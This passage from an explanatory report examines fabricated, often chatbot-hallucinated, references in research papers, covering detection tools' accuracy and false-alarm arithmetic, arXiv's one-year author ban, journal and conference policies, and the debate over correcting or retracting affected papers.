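| Veracity | The 100 riskiest of about 4,000 publications | 65 with a fake, 22 false alarms, 13 unclear |
| GPTZero | More than 700,000 citations in ICLR 2026 submissions | 9,000 flags for manual checking |
| Frontiers' in-house tool | Manuscripts sent to the publisher Frontiers | Flags in about 5%, some of them false alarms |
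| Scholar Sidekick | 100 real references | 7 flags, all false alarms |
| RefChecker | 104 references that Badalova and Mayr had verified | Flags on 32 of 33 problematic references and 36 of 71 correct ones |

Veracity was right about 65% to 78% of the publications that *Nature* checked, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. These were the publications the software rated most suspicious, so it would probably be less accurate on those it rated lower. RefChecker is the only tool in the table with a measure of both missed problems and false alarms. It caught nearly all the problems but also flagged half of the correct references, some of them only for minor details.

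### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate tool produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a journal screens 40,000 references, of which 1 in 400 is fake. Suppose its tool catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real references.

- There are 100 fakes, and the tool flags 95 of them.
- There are 39,900 real references, and it flags 399 of them.
- Of the 494 flags, 399 are wrong, or 81%.

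So about four out of five flags are false alarms. If 1 in 50 references were fake, close to the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for SSRN, the same tool would flag 760 fakes and 392 real references, and only about a third of the flags would be wrong. Accuracy in a test where half the references are fake is therefore a poor guide to how the tool will perform in an ordinary journal.

The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of references in a paper. If the tool's mistakes are independent, a manuscript with 40 real references has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. A journal that automatically rejected every flagged manuscript would therefore reject about a third of the manuscripts with 40 references, all of them real.

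Frontiers must be using a more cautious setting, or its errors cluster in a few manuscripts. Even if every flag were wrong, flagging 5% of manuscripts with 40 references each would mean about one false alarm per 800 references. A cautious setting gives the staff less to check, but it probably misses more fakes.

At ICLR 2026, GPTZero flagged about 1.3% of citations, so its false-alarm rate cannot have been much higher than the 1% in the example. There were still enough false alarms that ICLR had people check every flag. Area chairs, the researchers who oversee groups of submissions, made a first check, and the programme chairs then went through all the flagged references. At least three people looked at each affected paper. At five minutes per flag, checking 9,000 flags once would take 750 hours.

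The flags were also concentrated in about 1,000 manuscripts, an average of nine each. If GPTZero screened all of the roughly 20,000 submissions, flags spread at random would have appeared in more than 7,000 of them. Some authors may have cited many fakes, or certain reference styles may have repeatedly confused the software.

An early result from the same conference shows how selection can distort such figures. GPTZero scanned 300 submissions and reported confirmed fakes in 50. If those 300 had been typical, more than 3,000 submissions would have contained a fake, three times the number later found to have any flags. GPTZero expected to find only hundreds. Some of the affected papers had average review scores of 8 out of 10, so reviewers might well have let them through.

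### arXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced in a thread on X that arXiv will ban authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output (Dietterich, 2026). His examples are hallucinated references, chatbot comments left in the text, and made-up table data with a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them.

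The thread gives no end date for that last condition, which may hurt more than the ban itself because researchers in fast-moving fields post on arXiv to avoid waiting for peer review. The Next Web adds that one offence is enough, but a section chair must confirm the evidence and the author can appeal. Tay points out that Dietterich announced the rule on social media, not on a formal arXiv page, though he also explained it in an interview with *Nature*.

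When a user asked Dietterich about unfair enforcement, he replied that arXiv uses a standard detection algorithm to decide which papers need scrutiny, and acknowledged that both the algorithm and the moderators could be biased. The Next Web, however, says the rule spares arXiv from needing software to detect AI-written text. If the algorithm screens papers first, it may miss a paper whose author wrote the text but had a chatbot supply the references. Someone who used AI heavily and checked every reference would be more likely to face scrutiny, though the ban should not apply to them.

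A fake reference is also weaker evidence of unchecked language model output than a leftover chatbot comment is. An author could have copied the reference from Google Scholar, as people did before ChatGPT. That is still careless, but it is a different mistake, and an author could establish this on appeal by showing where the reference came from.

Dietterich says everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it. Users replying to him asked what would happen to someone whose name appeared on a paper without their knowledge, or to a large collaboration in which most members never see the reference list. One user suggested that arXiv ask co-authors to confirm they had agreed to be listed.

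Researchers also disagree about whether the ban will work. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, told *Nature* that banned authors would publish elsewhere. Dietterich answered that this was no reason for arXiv to accept their papers. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, said he had informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the low-quality AI material. If the same is true of fake references, banning those people could remove many fakes, but Zhao and colleagues did not count the people responsible. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted arXiv could enforce it at scale.

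arXiv's workload supports that doubt. Nearly 300 volunteers moderate about 1,000 arXiv papers a day, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet that carried a summary of an October report in *Nature*. If each paper had 30 references, there would be 30,000 to check each day. If 0.39% of those were fake and arXiv used the tool from the earlier example, moderators would get about 410 flags a day. Checking each flag for ten minutes would take 68 hours, or more than eight people working full time. 澎湃新闻 also says arXiv banned a group of authors over hallucinated references in May, but doesn't say how many authors were banned.

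arXiv has since limited how much each person can submit. From 1 October 2026, authors can post no more than two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and they generated almost 9,000 support requests that month. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland pointed out that co-authors can get around the limit by taking turns to submit. The limit gives moderators fewer papers to look at but does not make them check references. Dietterich said arXiv was testing moderation tools based on language models but was a long way from using them.

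### Rules at journals and conferences

Most other venues act against the paper and leave the author free to submit other work.

| Venue | What it does about a fake reference |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Rejects the paper once people confirm the fake; authors can appeal |
| ACL 2026 | Rejects the paper, even after acceptance |
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Sage | Rejects the paper, or asks for a revision if the conclusions stand and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
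| Taylor & Francis | Same choice as Sage; usually rejects if fakes are more than a small share of the references or seriously affect the paper |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor problems |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects the paper and bars its resubmission |

The last journal belongs to Taylor & Francis, whose general rule is milder, so what happens to an author can depend on the editor as much as on the publisher. Spokespeople described the publishers' rules to Naddaf and Quill and to Retraction Watch, and editors may apply them differently.

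Conferences can be strict because they have many submissions and a fixed date for publication. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that ICLR and NeurIPS both regard hallucinated citations as grounds for rejection or retraction. In November 2025, ICLR (2025) said it would also reject papers whose authors had used language models extensively without disclosing it. NeurIPS's 2026 guidelines for papers on datasets and evaluation make authors responsible for verifying their citations.

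The language-technology conference ACL caught fake references at two stages. Reviewers spotted many of them, and the organisers rejected those submissions. After acceptance, when authors no longer had to be anonymous, the organisers used software to flag citations in the final versions. Senior organisers checked every flagged citation, confirmed nonexistent works in over 100 papers, and rejected those papers too. ACL's rule covers invented references whether a person or a language model wrote them, so the organisers did not have to establish the source of each fake.

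NeurIPS 2025 faced a harder decision because GPTZero found fake references in 53 papers that the conference had already accepted. In a statistics blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) asks whether the conference should retract such papers or let the authors correct them.

Journals can also consult the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation that advises editors. COPE has updated its retraction guidelines and issued new guidance on expressions of concern, notices that warn readers about a paper whose problems a journal has not yet resolved. According to ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, the 2025 update supports retraction if something has compromised peer review or publication, and gives citation manipulation as an example. That term usually means adding citations to raise someone's citation count, so it would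 cover a paper mill that sells citations but fits a reference that a chatbot invented by accident much less well.

COPE members discussed irrelevant, mistaken and fabricated references again at an online forum on 22 June 2026, according to AcademicJobs' *Understanding the COPE Forum and Its Focus on Citation Practices*.

### Correct or retract

In a commentary published with the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that journals should retract every paper with a hallucinated reference. According to Retraction Watch, their two main reasons are that authors take responsibility for the entire paper when they put their names on it, and that retractions might make other authors check their references.

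David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, would decide whether to retract a paper based on how much the fake reference supports its results. Topaz would also retract when the fakes are central to the conclusions, but thinks a correction is more proportionate for one or two incidental ones. In a separate paper, Resnik and Hosseini say a fake reference amounts to misconduct in a review or a bibliometric study (a study of publication patterns) if the references serve as data that directly support the findings, because the author has then fabricated data.

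Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that institutions, not journals, decide whether it has occurred.

The table shows how these positions apply to two papers. The first is a review with 18 invented references out of 30, the proportion in the urinary surgery article from Topaz's audit. The second reports a well-conducted experiment but has one fake reference in its introduction.

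| Position | Review with 18 of 30 fake | Experiment with one incidental fake |
|---|---|---|
| Bauchner and Rivara | Retract | Retract |
| Topaz | Retract | Correct |
| Resnik | Retract, if the fakes support the conclusions | Correct |
| Resnik and Hosseini on misconduct | Fabricated data, if the references serve as data | Not fabricated data |
| PLOS on misconduct | Depends on intent | Depends on intent |

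The review is the easier case. Its findings summarize other people's studies, most of which don't exist. A correction would have to replace 18 sources and rewrite the conclusions drawn from them, which would amount to writing a new review. A journal can retract the paper without deciding whether the author meant to deceive anyone.

Intent matters when an institution decides whether to punish the author. An author who collected real studies and asked Copilot to format the list, as the PNAS authors said they did, could publish false references without intending to fabricate them. On PLOS's view, that lack of intent would count against a finding of misconduct, whereas Resnik and Hosseini's test depends mainly on what the references do in the paper. An author who knew that chatbots invent references and didn't check falls between that case and deliberate fabrication. One commenter on Retraction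 Watch's article describes not checking as bordering on reckless.

People disagree more sharply about whether a fake reference discredits a paper's experiment. Another commenter, who often finds fake references when reviewing papers, argues that they prove the authors neither read their sources nor wrote the paper. Topaz is a good counterexample, because he checked the citations in a commentary and still nearly published a fake one. One fake reference is a reason to examine the rest of a paper, but it doesn't show that the experiment is wrong.

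Retracting every affected paper would also be drastic. In Topaz's data, 91% of the 2,810 papers (about 2,560) had only one or two fabricated references. Some of these presumably report sound experiments or clinical trials, and readers would take a retraction to mean that the results are unreliable. The threat of retraction also might not deter authors who don't expect anyone to notice the fake references. Rejecting papers before publication, as ACL did, also gives authors a reason to check their references, without removing valid results from the literature.

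Bauchner and Rivara's rule is simpler than the alternative, which requires someone to read the paper and judge what purpose each fake reference served. An editor also can't assume that a single reported fake is the only one, since Topaz's audit probably missed most fakes. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's head of research integrity, told Naddaf and Quill that fake references more often reflect wider problems with a paper than an isolated accident. The editor should therefore check the whole reference list, and probably the data too, before settling for a correction.

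Hosseini says a journal must still publish a correction for an incidental fake reference, even if the findings are unaffected and the authors disclosed their use of AI. Cabanac wants journals to publish an expression of concern promptly and then decide whether to correct or retract. He compares a paper with hallucinated citations to a plane flying with nonexistent bolts. The comparison fits the review better than the experiment, because the experiment's results don't depend on a reference in the introduction.

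### What journals have done so far

By February 2026, publishers had issued a correction, retraction or other notice for at most 56 of the 2,810 affected papers in Topaz's audit, or less than 2%. Publishers probably did not know about the fake references in most of the other papers, because many were less than a year old and Topaz's group did not publish its findings until May. A new count would show how publishers responded after the audit was published.

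Individual cases since 2025 give some idea of what happens when someone does notice:

| Publication | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature book on machine learning | Publisher could not verify 25 of 46 references | Retraction |
| *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article | 12 of 14 references reportedly nonexistent | Retraction |
| PNAS commentary | Most of about a dozen references matched nothing | Retraction, July 2026 |
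| *Disability Studies Quarterly* article | False citations of six scholars | Retraction, by 31 March 2026 |
| *International Dental Journal* paper | One garbled reference to Cabanac's preprint | Correction, March 2026 |

In these five cases, journals retracted the papers with several false references and corrected the one with a single bad reference. This is closer to Topaz's position than to Bauchner and Rivara's, but these cases attracted attention and may not be typical. The journal corrected the dental paper about two months after Cabanac reported it on PubPeer. The five large publishers in *Nature*'s sample said they would investigate the publications flagged in the analysis.

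A notice on the citing paper may not reach the scholars whom the paper falsely cites. In Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed all six falsely cited scholars to apologise and tell them about the retraction. Richardson suspects that most hallucinated citations are never discovered.

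Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to screen papers they have already published. They also want indexing services to attach a warning to the record of each fake reference, so that authors who later find it in a database can see that the work doesn't exist.
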